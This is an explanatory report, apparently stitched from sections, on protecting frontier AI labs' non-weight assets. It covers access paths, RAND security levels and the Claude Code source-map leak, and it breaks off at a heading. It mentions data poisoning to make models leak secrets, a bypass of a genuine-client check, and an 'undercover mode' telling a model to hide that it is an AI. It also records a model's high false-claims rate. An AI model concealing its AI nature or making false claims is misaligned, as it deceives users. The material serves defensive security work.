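# Securing what frontier AI labs hold besides model weights: packages, previews, partners, contractors, evaluations and logs

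## What a frontier lab has to protect besides model weights

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its best-known secret is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A lab also holds source code, passwords and keys, the standing instructions it gives its models, records of what users have typed, test questions, and accounts that give access to unreleased models. These are non-weight assets, meaning anything other than weights that would harm the lab or others if it were stolen, exposed or altered. Many of them are stored on machines that belong to partners, contractors and software suppliers.

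Security planning for frontier AI has centred on the weights. This is arguably the wrong place to start, because intruders usually get in through ordinary code, accounts and suppliers rather than the weight store. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the main public evidence on that claim. Judging it requires some vocabulary and some background on why planning came to focus on weights.

### Why planning began with the weights

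The focus on weights comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. A model's weights are the product of everything a lab spends on it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids all of that expense. To use stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

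A stolen model also runs without the safeguards of the lab's own service, where the lab can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. A stolen copy does keep its training to refuse certain requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that thieves can remove this too. The lab also can't recall a stolen copy. By RAND's count, at least one leading model had leaked permanently by 2024, and perhaps a second.

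RAND's other reason was that weights, though hard to secure, are easier to secure than most of what surrounds them. They fill terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing someone moving them. Most people who work with a model need its answers, not the weights themselves, so the lab can put the weights behind a narrow interface that resists copying. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more staff need to know it than need access to the weights. Training data often comes from public websites.

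On those grounds, RAND left the secrecy of source code, architecture and training data out of scope, along with tampering and the misuse of legitimate access. It said that all of these matter, so its focus on weights doesn't imply that the rest is safe.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and searched for real attacks on other organisations. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Many are mundane, such as outdated software, exposed passwords, wrong settings, a forgotten second copy of a sensitive file, or a supplier with too much access. Others involve bribery or eavesdropping equipment, and the most extreme are armed break-in and military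 takeover.

The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of that class and every weaker one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later report on research know-how, reprint the definitions:

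| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
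| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the powers of a state |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

Each level adds measures to those below it. SL1 covers basics such as a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off staff laptops, and the lab reviews its suppliers' security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and requires two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the weight store. At SL5 the lab cuts the stored weights off from every outside network, except for the copies that serve users. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

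These levels have become the usual measure of lab security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which promises protections for weights and code based on RAND's recommendations, but only once its models show certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had itself written in its August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states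 using chains of previously unknown software flaws.

A rating of this kind is less informative about non-weight assets than it may seem. RAND counted an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker to steal weights, so copying a million customer conversations would not by itself have counted. The benchmarks do include measures for "other (nonweight) sensitive assets", such as installing software updates promptly and reviewing suppliers, but in a report on weight theft these serve mainly to close routes to the weights.

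A limit on outgoing data could stretch the theft of several terabytes over months, but it wouldn't protect a signing key, which is small enough to send out almost immediately under the same limit. Source code can't be kept behind an interface that hides it, because engineers have to read and edit it all day.

### The other assets and who wants them

Five groups might go after a lab's non-weight assets. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Competitors want to avoid doing the research themselves. States want the research too, as well as intelligence about people and the ability to use powerful models. Curious outsiders, such as hobbyists, journalists and independent security researchers, take apart published software to learn what a lab is planning. Most mean no harm, but they tend to post what they find publicly. Insiders are employees or contractors who already have access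 and may act out of greed, grievance or pressure from someone else. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but SL2 does not account for them.

| Asset | In plain words | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The programs that train, run and sell the models | Competitors, for the methods in it; criminals, for its flaws |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity or grant access | Criminals, who can use or resell them at once |
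| Code-signing certificates | The credentials by which a computer recognises software as coming from its stated maker | States and criminals who want to pass off altered software as the lab's |
| System prompts and feature flags | Standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message; remote switches that turn functions on or off | Curious outsiders looking for unannounced products |
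| Logs and telemetry | Records of conversations; data that software sends back about its use and performance | States, for what particular people asked; criminals, for blackmail |
| Evaluation material | The tasks, answers and results from tests of what a model can do | Competitors who want better scores; insiders who want an awkward result to disappear |
| Access to unreleased models | Accounts in a preview programme, which gives chosen organisations early or restricted access | States and criminals, for the model's abilities; curious outsiders, for a first look |
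| Contractors' files | Training examples and instructions that outside workers handle for the lab | Competitors, who can see what the lab is teaching its models |
| Algorithmic insights | Knowledge of how to train or run models better | Competitors and states; insiders can carry it out in their heads |

Motives overlap, and a thief who has no use for an asset can sell it to someone who does. Many of these thefts also take little skill. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed credentials and wrong settings.

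### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is loss of secrecy, in which someone reads or copies what they should not. RAND's 2024 report covers only this harm, and only for model weights. How much of the damage a lab can repair depends on the asset. It can replace a leaked password within minutes, but a competitor that has learned a training method can keep using it.

An attacker can harm a lab by altering an asset without stealing it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, warns that advanced AI systems are increasingly likely targets for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in a model's training data. Thiergart argued that China would still have a motive for sabotage if it caught up with American labs, because it would then gain little by stealing from them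 but might take a permanent lead by slowing them down at the right moment. She added that covert sabotage, with effects that build up gradually, could waste a lab's resources and be very hard to detect. Assets other than weights are also exposed to tampering. If someone secretly edits the results of a safety test, for example, a dangerous model may look fit for release.

The third harm is unauthorised use, in which someone runs the model on the lab's own machines through an account that is not theirs, without taking the weights. This is less severe than weight theft in one respect, because the lab can end it by closing the account if it notices. Until then, the intruder can use the model's abilities, and if the model is unreleased, its safeguards may be unfinished.

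A person can also copy a model through use, by collecting enough of its answers to train another model on them. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among its 38 vectors. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction. According to Xint, the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. That could make it cheaper to distill a rival model, even if the weights never left OpenAI.

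### How one account leads to another

Suppose a lab called Larch makes a desktop app for its model. Dana, an engineer there, starts the day by typing a password and touching a small hardware key. These two credentials log her in to Larch's single sign-on (SSO) system, which lets her open the code store, the staff chat and the tool that holds customers' support tickets with one login. All three services rely on the SSO system to confirm that she is Dana instead of checking her password themselves, so anyone who takes over her SSO session can get into all three.

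An outside firm answers Larch's support tickets. Its staff use a vendor account that Larch gave the firm in the ticket tool, and they work from laptops that Larch does not manage. Their office is a contractor environment, meaning systems run by or for outside workers who use them to handle a lab's work.

The app relies on a small piece of shared date-formatting code. A volunteer maintains it and publishes it on a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which developers install shared code. Every night Larch's build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into released software, fetches the newest version of this code, assembles the app and signs it with Larch's code-signing certificate. The pipeline needs its own credentials to do this, including a token that can read and change the code store.

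One evening an intruder takes over the volunteer's registry account and, without touching Larch's own systems, publishes a new version of the package with a few extra lines of code. Larch's pipeline accepts whatever the registry supplies, so that night it runs those lines with its own permissions, and they send the code-store token to the intruder. In the code store the intruder finds a forgotten settings file containing an administrator's password for the ticket tool and a key to an unreleased model that a few partners are testing. By morning the intruder can read customers' messages, use the unreleased model, and alter the next version of the app, all without taking the weights. The pipeline will sign the altered app like any other version, because a signature certifies where software came from and doesn't guarantee what is in it.

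This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which malicious code enters through borrowed components, build systems or software distribution channels. The route from the volunteer's account through the registry, the pipeline and the settings file to the unreleased model is an access path. Larch's attack surface is every point where such a path could start, including Dana's login, the volunteer's account and every laptop at the support firm. The blast radius of a compromised account, machine or vendor is everything an intruder can reach from it. The forgotten file extended the pipeline's blast radius to two systems unrelated to building the app. If the intruder had started from a laptop at the support firm instead, the vendor account would have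 given access to the tickets, and to nothing else if Larch had set its permissions narrowly.

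## Listing the assets and the ways to reach them

The forgotten settings file did so much damage at Larch because nobody there knew it existed. A lab can protect only what it knows it has, so the work begins with listing its assets and every place where a copy is stored. The next step is to map the accounts and systems that give access to them.

### Building the inventory

An inventory of assets is easier to start by asking people than by examining machines. Security staff can ask each team, from research to customer support, what it would hate to see in a newspaper and what would do harm if someone quietly changed it. Each answer becomes an entry with a named owner, who should know who needs the asset and who has access without needing it.

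Copies are harder to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list places where research know-how collects: personal devices, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned code repositories, drafts of conference talks and grant applications. They decline to prescribe one set of protections for each kind of know-how, because a training recipe may exist at once as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. For the same reason, the inventory should list each copy separately, including copies on a vendor's machines.

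Interviews miss things, so the list needs checking against records. The login system lists accounts, cloud bills point to forgotten storage, and supplier contracts name the firms that receive data. Network traffic is another check. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that limiting outbound traffic from its internal systems had forced it to understand how data was leaving them.

For each entry, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking how large and complex the asset is, how many people need it, in what form it exists, and whether outsiders could infer it from the product's behaviour. To help judge its value to a thief, they also suggest asking how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay useful. They wrote these questions for research methods, but most also apply to other assets. A system prompt, for instance, is small, and users can sometimes get a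 model to repeat it.

The finished inventory is sensitive in its own right, since it would show an intruder where to look.

### The catalogue

The table below covers the main non-weight assets. An endpoint is a network address to which programs send requests for a model to answer.

| Asset | What it contains | Where copies sit | Harm if read | Harm if altered | Replaceable after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
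| Source code | Programs that train, run and sell the models | Code store, laptops, build machines, backups, published packages | Rivals learn methods; intruders find flaws and stray passwords | Hidden malicious code enters every product built from it | No. The lab can fix flaws and change passwords, but rivals keep the methods |
| Signing keys | The secret part of a code-signing certificate | Ideally one protected device; sometimes build machines and backups | A thief can pass off malicious software as the lab's | The lab can't release updates | Yes, but the lab must revoke the old certificate and may have to sign its software again |
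| Unreleased model endpoints | Addresses and keys for using a model before release | Serving machines, testers' scripts, evaluation environments | Outsiders use a model whose safeguards may be unfinished | Testers unknowingly judge the wrong model | Keys and addresses, yes; answers already taken, no |
| Partner accounts | Logins and keys for customers, suppliers and preview partners | Partners' laptops, scripts and password stores | An intruder can do whatever the partner can | An intruder adds users or widens permissions | Yes, in minutes, once someone notices |
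| Training-data specifications | Instructions for annotators, model answers, rules for choosing data | Vendors' systems, shared drives, annotators' own machines | Rivals learn what the lab is teaching its models | Annotators produce bad data, and the model learns from it | No, though they go out of date |
| Evaluation tasks and answer keys | Test questions, correct answers, grading code | Evaluation machines, outside testers' systems | Developers can train on the answers, so scores lose their meaning | A dangerous model passes | Yes, but experts must write new tasks, and old scores no longer compare |
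| System prompts | Standing instructions to the model | Serving systems, code store, sometimes the app itself | Outsiders learn of unannounced functions and gaps in the rules | Every user gets a model with different instructions | Easy to rewrite, hard to keep secret |
| Logs | Users' messages, models' answers, actions that AI agents took | Serving systems, monitoring tools, customers' own systems | Exposes private questions and any passwords that users pasted in | An intruder erases the traces of a break-in | No |
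| Analytics data | Who uses which function and how often, sometimes with names and email addresses | Outside analytics suppliers, dashboards, spreadsheets | Reveals customers and helps criminals write convincing fake emails | Misleads the staff who rely on it | Personal details, no; business figures lose value with age |
| Feature flags | Names and settings of remote switches | Flag supplier's service, the app on users' machines | Outsiders learn of unannounced products | Someone turns off a safeguard for every user | Names, yes; the plans they gave away, no |
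| Internal documents and messages | Plans, research notes, drafts, conversations | Shared drives, chat, email, website tools, phones | Rivals learn methods and plans | Staff act on a forged instruction or approval | No |

A lab can usually replace an asset that confers authority, because it can cancel that authority, but it can't take back leaked knowledge. Almost all the effort to protect knowledge therefore has to go into preventing leaks. Early disclosure can't be undone either. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, leaked drafts pushed Anthropic into confirming an unreleased model sooner than it had planned.

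A single change to a feature flag or system prompt reaches every user of the product. These assets therefore rank much higher when the list accounts for tampering than when it considers only secrecy, which would put them near the bottom. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that protection against tampering gets too little attention in AI security generally, while confidentiality gets some and market forces take care of keeping services running.

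Logs should be rated high in both columns. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, logs from the company's coding agent can record users' prompts, the actions they approved, the results, and the network connections the system allowed or refused. OpenAI uses these logs to investigate security alerts, so an intruder who could edit them would be harder to catch.

An endpoint's value depends on the model behind it, and labs often have stronger models than the ones they sell. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

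### Drawing the access paths

An inventory records where assets are, but not how someone could reach them. A drawing shows those routes better than a list does. Each system, account and asset is a node, drawn as a dot. An edge, drawn as an arrow, runs from one node to another wherever control of the first gives access to the second. An access path is any chain of arrows that ends at an asset.

You can find a node's blast radius by marking every node that its arrows point to, then every node that those point to, and so on until a round adds nothing new. A short program can do this for thousands of nodes.

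Here is the invented lab Larch as a graph, with the forgotten settings file still in the code store:

| Node | Gives access to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's registry account | Build pipeline | The pipeline runs the newest version of the volunteer's package |
| Dana's login | Code store, staff chat, ticket tool | Single sign-on opens all three |
| Support-firm laptop | Customers' messages | The vendor account shows tickets and nothing else |
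| Build pipeline | Code store, signing certificate | The pipeline holds a token for the first and uses the second every night |
| Code store | Build pipeline, ticket tool, unreleased model | It holds the build instructions and the settings file |
| Ticket tool | Customers' messages | It stores them |

When we start from the volunteer's account, the first round marks the pipeline. The second adds the code store and the signing certificate, the third adds the ticket tool and the unreleased model, and the fourth adds customers' messages. The volunteer has never worked at Larch, yet their account has a blast radius of six nodes. Dana's login has a blast radius of seven, and the support-firm laptop has one of one node.

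Larch can reduce both blast radii without new security software. It first deletes the settings file and cancels the credentials in it, which removes two arrows. The volunteer's blast radius falls from six nodes to three, but Dana's falls only to six because her own login still opens the ticket tool. If Larch also locks the package to a version its engineers have reviewed, the volunteer's account no longer reaches anything.

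The graph can also be read backwards, from an asset to everything that can reach it. Before the clean-up, four nodes could reach the signing certificate: the pipeline, the code store, Dana's login and the volunteer's account. After the clean-up, the table lists nothing that can reach the unreleased model, but a few partners are testing it, so their keys are missing from the graph. Reading backwards from a valuable asset is a good way to catch such gaps.

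Each arrow needs a label showing whether it allows reading or changing. Suppose Larch gives the support firm an AI coding assistant that can search the whole code store. The laptop's blast radius grows from one node to three: the messages, the assistant and, through the assistant, the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this problem among their attack vectors, since an assistant with wider permissions than its users can show them code they couldn't open themselves. The path stops at the code store because the assistant can't change the build instructions. But if the settings file had still been in the code store, reading it would have been enough to get into the ticket tool and the unreleased model.

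Some arrows can require two starting nodes. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards describes such a rule for model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access expires automatically. An intruder with only one stolen account can't follow that arrow. The same idea suits signing keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting the most sensitive keys into shares, so that several holders must act together to use a key.

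Teams also tend to leave outward arrows off the graph. Many labs run untrusted programs in closed environments that can contact only a short list of approved addresses, and they judge each address by what data could escape through it. GitLab (2026), a maker of software-development tools, points out that an approved address is also a service with its own logins and flaws, which a program inside the environment can attack. Each address therefore needs an arrow on the graph.

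Real paths can be as short as Larch's. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key and used Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without taking weights or breaching the company's core networks. A map that started from the weight store would probably have missed that path.

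A graph like this represents a five-minute theft and a five-year operation with the same arrow, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are. It also goes out of date whenever someone creates an account.

### Know-how, which has no single place

Algorithmic insights are hard to place on any graph because some of the nodes are people. In the most detailed public work on protecting a non-weight asset, published at RAND on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study how to protect these insights. They drew on twenty experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten responded separately. They also interviewed eight experts individually and searched the literature for real cases.

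The insights are worth stealing because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's improvements would need only about a third as much computing for the same result. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To use it, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

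The catalogue of attacks extends RAND's 2024 work on weights. All 38 of the earlier vectors carry over, and six new ones bring the total to 44:

| Group | Vectors | Of which new | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Exploiting flaws in outdated software |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 0 | Tricking staff; finding exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | 0 | Breaking the login system itself |
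| Bypassing access controls | 2 | 0 | Wrong settings; less secure copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | Poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Bribery; planted job candidates; former employees; drawing secrets out in conversation |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Eavesdropping; watching or listening from outside or inside a building |
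| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Stolen laptops; reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Vendors with access; malicious shared code |

Five of the six new vectors involve someone talking, listening or looking. This follows from the main argument that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread out. A lab can confine weights to its servers, but it can't confine a method that researchers have to discuss, write down and turn into code. An attack such as photographing a whiteboard may be enough to capture a method, though it would be hopeless against terabytes of weights.

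The most valuable insights are not necessarily the bulkiest. Participants in the study thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence, which includes employees accidentally giving things away at conferences or parties, as the most serious group of threats. In one supporting example from 2016, testers hired to pick up sensitive information just by looking around offices at 46 companies succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

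Some of this evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. The ratings came from twenty people, of whom three specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have affected which items were rated highest. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that they were worth the money. Some insights are also too large to pass on in conversation. A complete training pipeline, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But the point about spread depends on how research teams work, so it would hold even if the ratings were wrong.

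The central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person and system holds only part of it. In the graph, this removes arrows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. Each level includes the measures of the level below and assumes the matching protections for weights. They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. The last column shows what an intruder gets by taking over her account or, at the higher levels, her team's systems.

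| Level | Some of the measures it adds | What the intruder gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models off the public internet; software that detects intrusions | The full recipe, and every other team's methods |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks; sharing only with those who need to know; no keys in code that runs on users' machines; formal exit procedures for leavers | Her team's material and a summary of the recipe |
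| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; codenamed compartments with access lists; no personal devices or USB drives; review of outside code; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Her team's compartment and a summary stripped of the techniques; unusual requests to other compartments raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; some networks cut off from the internet; no outside AI coding assistants; travel rules | Much the same, even with control of all her team's servers; hidden marks in each copy help to trace a leak |
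| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; staff who work in one compartment only; government-style vetting; no remote work; possibly living on site | Her compartment only, with no digital route to any other |

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, a manager asks what she needs and the other team sends a summary, which is probably the biggest improvement for the least money. By ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

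Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels cheap and close to what many labs may already do. ISL3 starts to slow people's work. The top two levels would change how a lab operates, might take years to prepare and could require government help. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were effective and costly, but disagreed about when they were worth the cost.

Several of the cheaper measures also protect other assets in the catalogue. Exit procedures close old accounts, and reviewing outside code would have stopped Larch's intruder at the first step. But like the levels for weights, these measures aim at secrecy and address tampering only where it helps someone steal.

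### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting the speed of outgoing data protects terabytes of weights far better than it protects a small key. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits (eight times its size in bytes) divided by the speed of the connection. The following figures illustrate the difference using assumed sizes, not measurements from any lab. A source map is a debugging file that lets someone turn compressed program code back into readable source.

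| Asset | Assumed size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 18.5 days |
| Source map | 60 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| Credential | 100 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing the weights being sent out over eighteen days, but not the source map being sent out in forty-eight seconds. Tightening the cap wouldn't solve this. To make the source map take as long as the weights, the lab would have to cut the speed to 300 bits a second. An ordinary one-megabyte document would then take more than seven hours to send, and the credential could still be sent in under three seconds.

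Limits on the amount of outgoing data help protect weights but do little for most of the assets listed here. Large archives of logs are a partial exception, since they can be as big as weights. For many other assets, the limits are irrelevant. A partner's key is already on the partner's laptop, and a source map that a lab publishes by mistake goes out as part of a normal release.

Labs have published little about limits on how fast data can leave their systems. The fullest account is in Anthropic's May 2025 report, which describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic called this one of its more experimental measures and did not disclose the limit. Explicitly citing the size of the weights, it expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make stealing them undetected very difficult, even for an intruder with deep access to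 its systems. Anthropic also says there that its wider security programme covers customer data and other intellectual property, but it doesn't claim that the bandwidth limits protect them.

The next step would be to disconnect the most sensitive systems altogether. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on corresponding physical security.

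OpenAI has reportedly restricted where data can go as well as who can see it. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a "deny-by-default" rule for internet connections from internal systems, some systems kept entirely offline, and "tenting", which limits information about a project to the people assigned to it. Unlike a speed cap, blocking unknown destinations can stop even a tiny file. But staff still need email, code hosting and dozens of outside services, and a stolen key fits into a message to any of them. Tenting is probably more useful for small assets, because it reduces the number of accounts and machines they could be sent from.

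## Checking what is published: software packages, source maps and file stores

A lab can also expose its secrets by publishing them by mistake, without any intruder. Anthropic did this twice within a week in March 2026. It left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone through the system behind its website, then released the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, in an ordinary update.

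### How private code gets into a public release

Programmers write a large program as many small files, using descriptive names and comments to explain the code to colleagues. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines these files into one or a few large ones so the program loads faster. It usually also minifies the code by removing comments and spaces and shortening names. At the invented lab Larch, a function called "refundUnusedCredits" might become "q". The program runs as before, but a reader has to work out what "q" does. Text that the program needs, such as a system prompt, stays in the file word for word.

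Minified code is also hard for Larch's own engineers to debug. When the app crashes, the error report might place the fault at character 48,210 of line 1. A source map translates that position back into an original file, line and name. According to documentation in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, a map's "sources" field gives the addresses of the original files, and its optional "sourcesContent" field holds their full text. A map that includes "sourcesContent" contains the whole program, including comments, and one without it still reveals names and some structure.

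Many build tools make source maps by default. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a paper on passwords and keys in live web applications, names Angular and webpack as examples. A map does no harm while it stays on the company's machines. But when a developer publishes a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, the package includes every file the developer has not explicitly excluded, as NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* explains. Developers usually list the exclusions in a file called .npmignore, and if nobody adds the maps to it, they are published with the program.

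### The Claude Code exposure

On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed a 59.8-megabyte source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm. Anyone who downloaded the package could recover about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of readable code. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Shou had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time. The Hacker News (2026) reported a few days later that the post had more than 28.8 million views, and that users of the code-hosting site GitHub had made over 82,000 copies of one public repository containing the code.

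Anthropic withdrew the version and called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the process rather than the employee and said his team had since improved the automation.

Some early accounts blamed the leak on a known bug in Bun, the tool Anthropic used to build Claude Code. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) and NodeSource repeated this explanation. But Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affects a development web server that Claude Code does not use (akitaonrails, 2026, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*). The simplest explanation is that the build produced a source map and no rule kept it out of the package.

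Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this. The denial is not very reassuring, since it implies that the safeguards were in use and still failed to stop the source map from being published.

Accounts also differ on where the source code was. Axios's *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* say the map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* attributes that claim to Shou. But at least two people rebuilt the code from the map itself, using its "sourcesContent" field. One of them recovered 4,756 files, according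 to SourcePulse's *claude-code-sourcemap*. Of these, 1,884 were in TypeScript, the language Claude Code is written in, and most of the rest were probably from third-party libraries. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, lists another reconstruction, started about six hours after Shou's post.

The source map contained the source code. The archive probably existed too, since cloudmagazin (2026) describes both. If so, Anthropic had two leaks to close, because withdrawing the package would have left the archive online.

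Nolan and Axios both report an earlier exposure of Claude Code's source, which Nolan dates to February 2025. InfoQ calls the 2026 incident "reportedly the third" of its kind but gives no details that would distinguish a second incident from the first. One earlier exposure is well supported, and Anthropic had more than a year after it to add a check for map files.

### What the code revealed

The leaked code was a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. It included the system prompts and 44 feature flags for functions that Anthropic had built but not released. One of these, KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background without waiting for a user. Another, ULTRAPLAN, would send difficult planning to a remote model that could work on it for up to half an hour.

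The source map also contained internal names, including the model names Capybara, Fennec and Numbat. Some comments recorded test results. VentureBeat found one that gave a false-claims rate of 29 to 30 percent for the eighth version of Capybara, compared with 16.7 percent for the fourth. Xie reports that the map also contained addresses of internal databases.

The developer alex000kim (2026) read the code on the day of the leak and described its measures against copying. One added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, to spoil the data of any rival who recorded the traffic to train another model. Another was meant to prove to Anthropic's servers that a request came from the genuine Claude Code program. An "undercover mode" instructed the model to leave internal names out of its contributions to public software projects and not to mention that it was an AI.

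The leak did not include model weights, as Nolan notes. Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

### How much harm it did

Some developers thought the leak hardly mattered. InfoQ quotes a commenter who argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because the minified program was public and contained the prompts in readable form. Google and OpenAI had also voluntarily published the code of their own command-line coding tools.

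The argument is right about prompts and released functions, but the test results were new, because they were in comments, which minifying removes. Many of the unreleased functions were new too. According to akitaonrails, the public build left out the code behind many of the flags, so studying the minified program would not have revealed them. alex000kim considered the flags the real damage, because rivals would still know Anthropic's plans even if it rewrote its code.

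Rivals' gains are much harder to estimate. VentureBeat called the leak a "$2.5 billion boost in collective intelligence" for competitors, but that figure is Claude Code's annual revenue, so it doesn't measure what anyone learned. Axios judged that the leak would not sink Anthropic, though it gave competitors a free education in building a coding agent. That seems about right, because designs for managing an agent's memory or coordinating several agents are modest algorithmic insights that save a competent rival some experiments. The product plans lose value as Anthropic releases the features.

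There is less evidence that attackers benefited. Straiker, an AI security company, told The Hacker News that attackers could now study how Claude Code condenses long sessions and write malicious text that survives the condensing. This is plausible but remains a prediction. Paz was more concerned about details of Anthropic's internal interfaces, which might help a skilled attacker work around safeguards.

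Within a day of the source code leak, outside developers announced that they had defeated the check for genuine copies of Claude Code. akitaonrails attributes this to the leak, but one of the developers said he extracted the method from the compiled program, which every user already had. The leaked code may only have helped him work out where to look.

The best-documented harm fell on people who went looking for the leaked code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that within 24 hours criminals were offering fake copies that installed password-stealing software. They had used the names of more than 25 other products in the same way since February, so they needed only news of the leak, not the code. Trend Micro found 104 new GitHub repositories with related names in the first week and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The Hacker News first reported that someone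 had registered five package names from the leaked code to trap people trying to build it, then added that Anthropic had probably reserved the names itself. An attack on axios, a package Claude Code uses, took place on the day of the leak but was unrelated.

The exposure is mixed evidence for the claim that breaches begin outside the weight store. A packaging rule unrelated to the weights failed and exposed half a million lines of code, but none of these accounts describes anyone using that code to get further into Anthropic.

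### The files behind Anthropic's website

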